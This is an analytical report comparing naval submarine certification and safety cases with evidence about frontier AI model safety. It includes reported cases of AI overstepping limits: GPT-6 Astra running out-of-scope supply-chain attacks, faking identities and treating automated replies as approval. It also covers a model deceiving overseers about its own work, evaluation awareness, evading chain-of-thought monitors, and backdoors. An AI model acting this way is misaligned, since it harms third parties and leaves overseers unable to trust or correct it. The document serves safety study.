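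A dynamic safety case would handle new discoveries better than the Navy's re-entry procedure, which begins only when someone does work on the submarine. A certificate can go out of date even if the model's weights haven't changed. The two would work well together, with re-entry control recording what the developer changed and the dynamic safety case tracking what everyone had learned. Neither establishes who must act when a claim fails, so the certificate should state in advance who restricts the model.

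### Why some capabilities surface late

Testers miss things partly because they lack time. A source quoted by Axios in July 2026 said independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before its release, but companies in a hurry had cut this to as little as five days. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on one of AISI's newest tests took 42.6 hours, so an evaluator with five days could have repeated the test only a few times without running several attempts at once.

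Even the developer's own view of a model can change quickly. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. A few days of evaluations had changed its assessment. OpenAI had almost a month to respond before release, but it could just as easily have made such a discovery afterwards.

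The tests also have to become harder as the models improve. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on simulated networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Harder tests take time to build, and developers don't usually wait for them.

Some dangerous behaviour is hard to anticipate. AISI used earlier incidents to design a test of whether models would attack targets they had no permission to touch. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI considers this method valuable but warns that it doesn't solve the problem of finding failures no earlier model has shown.

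### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and AISI published the results of that test on 28 September. In a simulated security exercise, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise's scope in 29.2% of runs, planting malicious code in software that other people would install. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

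Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed an attack.

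OpenAI knew about the problem at the time of approval, although the public learned the details after the release. AISI had done the work before release, and OpenAI's system card described the finding, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Under SUBSAFE, someone with authority would have had to formally accept the problem or require a fix.

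OpenAI had reported a much better result from its own test, which gave models difficult or impossible tasks and measured how often they went beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its normal safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. The two tests used different situations, so both results could be correct. But a certificate stating that Astra always stays within its limits, based on OpenAI's 0%, would have been wrong.

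AISI's result has limits too. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI concluded only that the model could possibly attempt something similar in the real world.

On 1 December, almost three months after Astra's release, AISI reported that the model had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with serious defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it was able to complete. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra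 cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important ways the test differed from a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a standard Windows protection was off. A configuration error also let the models start with more access than intended. But AISI thinks the models could do even better with a stronger harness, more computing power or human help.

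Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had found in September that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was not fully hardened, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But anyone who had concluded from Irregular's result that well-defended companies were safe from Astra would have had to reconsider in December.

Whether Zero Energy should have reopened a certificate depends on what the certificate claimed. OpenAI had already placed Astra at its Critical level before release, after the model built a working attack on a web browser and found a way to take control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards had to prevent people from using Astra for complete attacks on hardened targets. If the certificate depended on those safeguards, the December result did little to undermine it, because AISI had turned the safeguards off. If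 the certificate claimed that the weights could not carry out such an attack, it would have to be withdrawn or revised.

### Restricting a model that is already in use

When the Navy doubts part of a submarine, it can limit how deep the crew may dive. Water pressure rises steadily with depth, so staying shallow reduces the load on every joint, including any bad ones nobody has found. The crew can check a gauge to see that they are within the limit, and the submarine can still do useful work. Scorpion was under such a restriction when it sank, so a depth limit does not guarantee safety from other dangers or from a submarine's poor condition.

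Limiting access is the closest remedy AI developers commonly use. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by noting that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests, and customers who wanted wider access had to pass an extra security check.

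This reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but it doesn't make the model less capable for those who pass the check. It also gives little protection against a model that exceeds its instructions, because an honest security researcher could unintentionally set off an attack like the ones AISI saw.

Restricting the model's tools or computing power would be more like a depth limit, because it would apply to every user. Cutting off internet access can prevent many kinds of harm, as long as the barrier holds. Limits on reasoning are less reliable. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 98.6% on ARC Prize's puzzles at the maximum reasoning setting and 96.7% with reasoning set to "none". A developer that lowered the setting might barely weaken the model, so it would have to test the restricted model before relying on the limit.

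If restrictions aren't enough, the developer can withdraw the model. Developers run most closed models on computers they control, so they can switch one off for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 after the government imposed export controls. This is much faster than bringing a submarine home. But withdrawal could disrupt hospitals, businesses or government offices that have come to depend on the model, and it can't recover stolen weights or undo an attack.

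None of this works well for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer can remove its own copy, but other people will still have theirs and can retrain the model to undo its safeguards. In October, AISI reported on open-weight models of proteins whose developers had filtered dangerous information out of the training data. The filtering worked, but further tuning might reverse its effect.

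Restricting a closed model also helps only until open-weight models catch up. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open model could match it between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the largest recent advances, so catching up to Astra could take longer.

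Re-entry control can't help once the weights are public, because nobody has to tell the developer before changing them. Anyone certifying an open-weight model would have to assume from the start that people will fine-tune it, remove the safeguards and run it in the best harness they can build.

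## What could count as objective quality evidence that a model is safe?

Once a developer has decided what a certificate covers, it needs evidence that the covered model is safe. The Navy has strict rules about what counts as evidence, and much of what AI developers publish would satisfy only some of them.

Objective quality evidence is a recorded fact that someone else can verify. *UFC 4-390-01*, a US military design document, adds that the fact can be quantitative or qualitative but must relate to specific quality requirements. An X-ray of a welded joint qualifies, unlike an experienced welder's opinion that the joint is probably fine.

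### The file for one weld

Suppose a shipyard welds together two lengths of pipe that will carry seawater at full pressure. The details vary with the metal and the job, but the file would look something like this:

| Record | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Mill certificate | The composition and strength of the batch of metal |
| Receipt and storage records | That this pipe came from that batch and nobody mixed it with other stock |
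| Filler metal record | That the welder used the right material to make the joint |
| Procedure and qualification | That the yard had proved the method and the welder was qualified to use it that day |
| Joint record | Which joint it is, who welded it and when |
| Inspection report and X-ray film | What the inspector found and which standard applied |
| Calibration record | That the inspector's equipment was accurate |
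| Pressure test | That the finished joint held |
| Signed acceptance | Who decided that the records met the requirements |

Each record concerns one item or batch. *Objective Quality Evidence Definitions* (2025), a list from the Australian submarine builder ASC, includes a heat-treatment record for a type of bronze. In this record, the supplier states that the batch used in the delivered item was heat-treated. A statement about the supplier's normal practice would not be enough.

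The Navy also cares how people keep these records. Auditors who use *Supplier Control of Objective Quality Evidence*, a checklist for the Navy's suppliers, check whether the records trace back to material certificates and tests, whether they include subcontractors' work, and how staff correct mistakes. One acceptable way to correct an entry is to draw a single line through it and add initials and a date, so that the original stays readable.

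Four criteria follow from a file like this:

- Another party can verify the evidence. A second inspector can look at the same X-ray film.
- The evidence is traceable to the very item, and not just to others of the same type.
- It measures the property claimed. An X-ray can reveal a cavity in a weld but can't establish that the pipe is made of the right alloy, so the file needs a mill certificate too.
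- Someone recorded it when the work was done. A record that staff reconstruct years later depends on their memories and on their wish to have done the job properly.

### Six kinds of evidence about a model

Developers and outside testers already collect a great deal of information about models. The six main kinds do roughly this well against the Navy's criteria:

| Evidence | Can outsiders verify it? | Is it traceable to the exact model? | Does it measure safety? | Is it recorded at the time? |
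|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Yes, with access to the model and questions | Yes, if testers record the weights, harness and settings | Only where safety depends on the model lacking a skill | Usually |
| Attacks on safeguards | They can repeat a successful attack | Yes, on the same condition | Only against the attacks that someone tried | Usually |
| Alignment audits | Partly, with access | Yes, on the same condition | Only in staged situations, which the model may recognise | Usually |
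| Interpretability findings | Only with access to the weights | Yes, directly | Nobody knows how much the methods miss | Researchers can work later from saved weights |
| Records of training | Rarely | Yes, if they are complete | They show what went into the model, not how it will behave | Yes, if nobody can edit them |
| Logs from use | Rarely | Yes, if they include version numbers | Yes, for the uses they cover | Yes, on the same condition |

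Capability tests are the easiest evidence to check, because an outsider with the same model and questions can rerun them. But if testers publish the questions, later models may be trained on them and score well without having the skill. Keeping the questions secret reduces that risk but leaves outsiders with less to check. The Navy doesn't face this tradeoff, because publishing an inspection standard doesn't affect the welds.

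Some measurements are hard to verify simply because outsiders can't reproduce them. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants to base limits on AI capability partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but the figures it published for its own models come from its internal code. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. For a model that depends heavily on such reasoning, perplexity therefore falls short on two of the four criteria.

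AI companies test safeguards by attacking them, which they call red-teaming. A successful attack proves that the safeguard can fail, but an unsuccessful one proves only that those attackers did not get through with the time and methods they had, so the record should include the time and methods. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models continuously trying to escape its research systems and reach the internet. One advantage is that the attackers improve along with the models. However, if the models didn't try very hard, the record could show no escapes even if the system were insecure.

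In an alignment audit, testers look for bad tendencies, such as lying or exceeding instructions, rather than for skills. The results can stop a release. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* describes how OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

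That result is easier to trust than a good one would have been, because a lie in a test shows that the model can lie, even if the test is flawed. If the model had been honest throughout, OpenAI would still have had to ask whether the test was too easy or the model had recognized that it was being tested.

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model. Their findings apply to a specific set of weights, as an X-ray applies to a specific weld, and might one day reveal that a model behaves well only when someone is watching. But researchers can't yet say how much hidden deception their methods could miss, whereas radiographers know what a crack looks like on film and roughly how small a crack they can miss.

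Training records, the apparent counterpart to mill certificates, reveal much less about the finished product. Engineers can predict a lot about a pipe's strength from the composition and treatment of its metal, but nobody can predict a model's behaviour nearly as well from a list of its training data. The records are better for answering narrow questions about what the developer did, such as whether it filtered out certain documents or rewarded the model for cheating.

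Logs are the most direct evidence of a model's safety because they record what it did in real work, but somebody has to use the model first. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported on a model trained for long tasks. Limited use inside the company revealed failures that its tests had missed, and the company paused access. It then turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring over whole tasks and restored limited access.

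The new tests may be better evidence than the old ones, because OpenAI found that when the model improved on them, it also behaved more safely in actual use. Every test needs this kind of link between its results and behavior outside the test. OpenAI also concluded that a useful test should resemble real work in the mix and length of its tasks. Outsiders would need to see the logs to confirm the improvement.

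### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, whereas an inspector's presence can't make a weld stronger. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". In one OpenAI experiment, its rate rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 test runs, and never in a run where it recognises the test. Nobody knows what it would have done in the runs it recognised if it had thought they were real. If it recognises 20 tests, the true rate of misbehaviour could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, and if it recognises 206, anywhere from 1% to 21.6%. The top of each range is the rate if the model would have misbehaved in every test it recognised. That is probably too pessimistic, but the tester can't rule it out from these results alone.

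The count of tests the model recognised may also be too low. Testers often identify these tests by reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and this method would miss any test the model recognised but didn't mention.

Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Logs from real use can reveal the same kind of difference in an AI model's behavior, though the model might suspect that someone is monitoring its real work too.

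The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes OpenAI guidelines under which developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which this evaluation awareness blocks further work. An evidence file could include the measured rate of evaluation awareness beside the test result, as a laboratory reports its margin of error.

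### Faults in the measuring instrument

The Navy's file includes a calibration record because a faulty gauge can make a good pipe look bad or a bad one look good. AI tests need a similar record, as two well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) have shown.

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can solve real programming problems, and a program checks each answer automatically. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82, or roughly one in six of the whole benchmark) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

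FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI, a research organisation. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Experts had written and checked these problems, so a test of something as vague as honesty may well contain errors too.

The two faults in SWE-bench Verified distort scores in opposite directions. Seeing the problems in advance makes a model look more skilled than it is, while a faulty check makes it look less skilled. Although advance exposure is the embarrassing fault on a benchmark that companies use for advertising, a faulty check is worse on a test for dangerous hacking skills, because the developer might conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

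Even a sound set of tasks can produce several results. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR arrived at three incompatible time horizons, depending on how it counted cheating, and it did not consider the figures robust. A run in which the model cheats to get the right result can be counted as either a success or a failure, and excluding such runs discards some of the hardest tasks or the most revealing behaviour.

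Whether to count a model's cheating as success or failure depends on the claim the test is meant to support. Someone worried about what the model could achieve by any means might count it as success, but someone deciding whether to trust the model with the work would count it as failure and regard it as the most important finding. A developer should choose the rule before the test so that it can't later pick whichever number favors release.

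### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning can be valuable evidence because a monitor might catch a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

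OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. The company has also found, according to InfoCom, that monitoring generally gets harder as models become more capable. It proposes that the first capability limit should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. That is a sensible place to stop and check, because the evidence from monitoring would be getting worse as models became able to do more damage.

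Developers can also damage this evidence. If they reward a model for reasoning that looks innocent, it may learn to produce such reasoning while behaving as before. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI therefore advises developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training. An outsider who wants to rely on a model's chain of thought should first ask for the training record to see whether the developer followed that advice.

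### Why the evidence needs an argument

The weld file contains almost no argument because naval engineers worked out long ago which alloy, joint type and test pressure a pipe needs, and wrote them into a specification. The inspector only has to check that the records match it. Leveson notes that SUBSAFE does not use probabilistic risk assessment, because people usually can't verify its estimates.

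No such specification connects a model's score on a hacking test with the chance of a disaster. Somebody has to explain why the score is reassuring, and a safety case is a way to present that explanation. The developer normally writes the case, and a regulator or another reviewer judges it. British nuclear regulators first formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries adopted them later.

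Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The scope is the system and conditions the case covers, and the objectives define "safe enough". The arguments are the reasons for concluding that the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports those arguments. The reviewer should assume the system is unsafe until the case is convincing.

In their example, a model poses unacceptable risk if it has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The evidence includes consultations with experts, reports from attackers, forecasts of later improvement, and test results and the program that produced them. Another party could check much of this evidence. But nobody could watch a model long enough to measure a rate of one event in ten million years, so the step from the evidence to that number depends entirely on the argument.

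*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early framework, sorts arguments that a model is safe into four groups. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model can be trusted not to cause one even though it is capable of it, or that credible AI advisers judge the model safe. Inability is the easiest to support with tests. OpenAI gave up that argument for hacking when it placed Astra at its Critical level, so it now has to rely on controls and trustworthiness, for which the evidence is weaker.

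### Cases written to convince

Leveson, one of the best-known critics of safety cases, warns that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the wider criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because they are hard to write and review. They add that practitioners mostly consider the method effective but that there is little empirical evidence for this.

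The most notorious example is the RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case could have prevented the accident. The existing one left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, so preparing the safety case became a matter of filling in forms.

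Haddon-Cave criticized the quality of the case and the attitude of the people who wrote it. He wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter and rename them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea of risk cases.

Feakins and colleagues work on safety assurance, the engineering discipline that safety cases come from. They think AI researchers have borrowed the method's name and reputation but left out much of what makes it work. Engineers start a traditional safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until the system is retired, recording the hazards they find and what they change in response. Feakins's group argues that AI safety cases usually come after development and amount to a claim that the developer tested the model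 and couldn't find a serious problem.

Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft engines. An engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not just because it passed the final tests. Similarly, an AI developer that identified a hazard could change its training data or methods and record why. Feakins and colleagues also found gaps in the reasoning of some published sketches. One cited evidence for its claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but didn't explain why that evidence was sufficient.

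Much of this criticism is fair, but engineers know far more about how a design decision affects an engine than AI developers know about how a training decision affects a model. A record of careful decisions would therefore be weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an engine. It would still help a reviewer see whether the developer had looked for problems early or had written the safety case around results it already had, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

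### A quarrel over words

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a harsher accusation. They write mainly about military uses of AI and accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing its meaning. They give several examples:

- Safety traditionally means that a system doesn't harm people or its surroundings in a particular use. AI companies often use the word for a model's general capabilities or its obedience to human intentions.
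- A safety case should demonstrate that a system meets a limit on risk that society has already set. Google DeepMind's framework used a safety case to help set a target for its safeguards.
- In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. In AI, red-teaming usually means trying to get harmful answers from a model.

Words often change meaning when one field borrows them from another, and a clear definition would resolve most of the confusion. The accusation about limits is more serious. The most demanding standard in established safety engineering allows a protective system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with companies' claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", which include neither a number nor a definition. They believe elected governments and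 regulators should decide how much risk the public will accept, and engineers should only estimate the risk.

They are less persuasive when they treat a model undermining safety measures as speculation, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the year after they wrote. But the break-in makes their point about limits more important. If models can behave this way, somebody has to decide how often is acceptable, and at present the developers usually do.

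### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI has moved closer to the traditional method. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that in August 2026 the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment". OpenAI therefore needed some way to decide when it had enough evidence.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier run of this kind. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

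*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process. Someone outside the group that wrote the case would prepare a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team would have to reply. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any one of them could stop the run. Auditors would get enough access to check the case's claims. If a discovery such as a flaw in the company's security undermined the case, a plan for pausing the affected runs would take effect.

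The dissent report is a good answer to Leveson because it gives someone the job of proving the case wrong. Clymer and colleagues had suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and that the Ministry of Defence had already rejected risk cases. That doesn't seem a strong reason against writing both. It matters more whether the dissenter is free to be blunt about a colleague's work.

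OpenAI would also store records of agents' actions where nobody can later alter them, which meets the Navy's requirement for records made at the time. Such storage is stricter than a paper form in one respect, because even an honest correction would have to go in a new entry.

These guidelines covered reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model. By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. Feakins and colleagues criticise other researchers for dividing a model's life into separate cases, because decisions in training affect what happens after release. OpenAI could avoid this problem by carrying unresolved hazards forward from each review to the next. Thezvi wasn't sure the September proposal would be enough, but thought it would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of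 current practice if fully carried out.

### An evidence file for one claim

A developer could start with a claim much narrower than "this model is safe". thezvi reproduces four claims that Apollo Research is assessing at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about internal use is the most like a claim about a weld, because it concerns whether something happened.

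Suppose a company claims that one version of its model, working in the company's own coding harness, did not try to get around its restrictions between 1 and 30 November. Its file might look like this:

| Record | Nearest equivalent for a weld | Is it available now? |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights, with versions of the harness and safeguards | Joint record | Yes |
| Training record, including whether graders saw the model's reasoning | Mill certificate | Partly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it is complete. |
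| Definition of an attempt to get around restrictions, written before the review | Acceptance standard | **Missing.** Each company writes its own. |
| Transcript of every session, in storage that nobody can alter | Record of the work | Yes, but someone has to confirm that no session went unrecorded. |
| Every alert from the monitor, with the reviewer's decision | Inspection report | Yes |
| Share of deliberately planted violations that the monitor caught | Calibration record | Partly. It covers only the kinds that someone thought to plant. |
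| People's review of a random sample of sessions without alerts | Second inspection | Yes, at some cost |
| How often the model suspected that someone was watching | None | Partly. The model may not mention it. |
| Proof that the model's written reasoning reveals its intentions | None | **Missing** |
| Outside assessor's report, including the evidence | Independent audit | Partly. Assessors have begun this work, but companies can remove evidence. |
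| Signature of someone with authority to reject the claim | Signed acceptance | **Missing** in most companies, where managers can overrule the reviewer. |

The missing definition would be the easiest gap to fill. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's view that international standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Companies could begin by agreeing on a few clear cases, such as a model using a password it was not given or switching off its own monitor.

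The calibration record needs the most careful reading. Suppose the monitor catches 95 of 100 planted violations and finds none in 50,000 real sessions. This is good evidence that violations like the planted ones were rare or absent, but it reveals very little about evasion methods that nobody had imagined. The sample of sessions that people read might reveal such a method, but only if it was used often enough to appear there and a reader recognised it.

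Outside assessors can make the file much more credible, but their readers may have to take some of it on trust. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, which may include the evidence behind a conclusion, though Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and will list the questions it couldn't assess. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The naval criterion requires that someone independent of the developer can see the complete file and check it. It doesn't require publication, since submarine records are hardly public either. A regulator's examiners could check the complete file without publishing anything.

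Even a complete file would support a claim only about November. To use the file in December, a developer would have to show that the model was still doing much the same work with the same tools.

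## Is there anything in AI that can serve as an engineering margin?

A weld's records are useful because engineers already know how strong a sound weld is and how much pressure the sea will put on it. The difference between the two is the margin. Nobody can calculate such a margin for a frontier model. Developers have several partial substitutes, and the most dependable ones limit what a model can access rather than measure how safe it is.

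### How a submarine's margin works

Take a textbook submarine, with invented figures. Seawater adds roughly one atmosphere of pressure for every 10 metres of depth. If the crew may go no deeper than 300 metres, the greatest pressure they expect on the hull is about 30 atmospheres. Suppose the designers calculate that the hull would collapse at 45 atmospheres, or 450 metres. The safety factor is the load at which the hull fails divided by the greatest load expected:

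safety factor = 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5

The spare strength covers small errors in the designers' assumptions. The steel may be weaker than certified, the hull may not be perfectly round, or the crew may overshoot their depth. With a factor of 1.5, the hull could lose a third of its strength and still just hold at 300 metres.

Engineers trust this figure because they know the load, a single quantity that the crew can read off a gauge. They also know that a hull fails when the steel yields or the shell buckles, and they can crush scale models to check their calculations. Finally, the hull behaves predictably between tested depths. A hull that held at 200 and 300 metres will hold at 250, and the strain in the steel rises steadily with depth.

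Collapse is sudden, and a small dent can bring it on early. Corrosion and repeated dives also reduce the margin over the years. But engineers understand these effects well enough to allow for them and know what to inspect.

### What a learned system lacks

Software engineers have never had a margin of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that a mechanical engineer can build a part to survive harsher conditions than it will face, then expect it to be very reliable in normal ones. This works only if the part has an identifiable source of stress and responds to it smoothly. Software usually meets neither condition. It fails on particular, unobvious combinations of events, which may look no more demanding than any others.

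They were writing about conventional programs, but the same is true of AI models. Long tasks and determined attackers make a model more likely to fail, so something like stress exists. But nobody can show that one request is 1.5 times as stressful as another in a way that predicts when the model will fail.

AI systems can also fail in an open-ended number of ways, whereas a steel hull doesn't gain new ways of failing when it is built larger. Before AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, few people would have listed inventing identities to dispute accurate security reviews as a possible failure.

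The lack of smoothness is probably the most serious problem. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model a "backdoor" that made it misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in its instructions. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor. A tester could try a million prompts that closely resembled the trigger, see perfect behaviour every time, and learn nothing about the trigger itself.

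Small changes to the model can have wide effects too. Dung and Mai describe research in which models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code began to behave badly in many unrelated areas.

Some properties of models do change smoothly. For example, developers can often predict a new model's average performance from the computing power used to train it. But safety depends on the model's worst behavior, just as a submarine's safety depends on its weakest pipe joint rather than the average strength of the batch.

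### Counting tests instead

Without a margin, a developer can fall back on statistics. Suppose a model has the same chance, p, of a serious failure each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to know how high p could be before such a clean run would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5%, then

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

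because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean tests, and a popular model might still fail often at that rate:

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures possible in a billion uses |
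|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, so the true number of failures could be zero. But a single failure during the tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If the developer then retrains the model to fix the fault, the count should restart from zero, because the earlier tests were run on the old weights. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix to an ordinary program can also introduce a worse fault than the one it removed, and that only a long run without failure can give confidence in the fix.

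A large company could easily ask a model three million short questions, but three million long tasks would take far longer. If each run took 42.6 hours, the median for Astra's successful runs in AISI's test, one copy of the model would need about 14,600 years. Ten thousand copies working in parallel would need almost a year and a half, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model.

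Somebody also has to grade the answers. At a minute each, three million answers would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. An automatic grader is much faster, but if it misses half the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

### When the formula doesn't apply

The formula also depends on conditions that are hard to meet. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that testers must draw cases at random from real use, reproduce the real environment and judge every result correctly. The future must also resemble the past. The paper calls this very demanding even for conventional software with a modest target, such as one failure in a thousand.

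For a frontier model, most of these conditions fail in some way:

- People keep finding new uses for a model, so last month's requests are not a fair sample of next month's.
- A million variations on one prompt are not a million independent tests.
- The model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use.
- The developer changes the harness, and a model with memory accumulates information that it didn't have during the tests.

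Attackers cause a different problem because they don't choose their prompts at random. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, an ordinary user will probably never type it. But an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others, so the low rate doesn't protect against attackers.

### How far testing can go

Aviation engineers understood the limits of testing long before frontier models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers running a single copy would expect to wait over a million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the expected wait would be 114 years.

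Developers would probably take too long to reach the target by fixing faults as they find them. Butler and Finelli projected this kind of improvement forward using data from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug and on fewer than 0.1% after they removed six. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

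The trend slows because frequent faults show up early, and the ones that remain are rare. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures increased less than fourfold while total testing time increased almost twelvefold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

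A system with many rare faults can fail as often as one with a few common faults. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two systems that each fail once in a million uses. One has 100 serious faults and the other has 100,000, each of them a thousand times rarer. After a billion uses, the owners of the first system will have seen essentially all its faults and can fix them, while the owners of the second will have seen about 1%. Nobody knows which system a frontier model resembles more, but people keep finding new jailbreaks, which suggests the second.

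Butler and Finelli describe one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing to their target takes 16 days. An AI model that made one short, rare decision, such as whether to raise a particular alarm, might be testable this way. But most frontier models handle huge numbers of requests and work on some of them for hours.

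### Where airliners get their confidence

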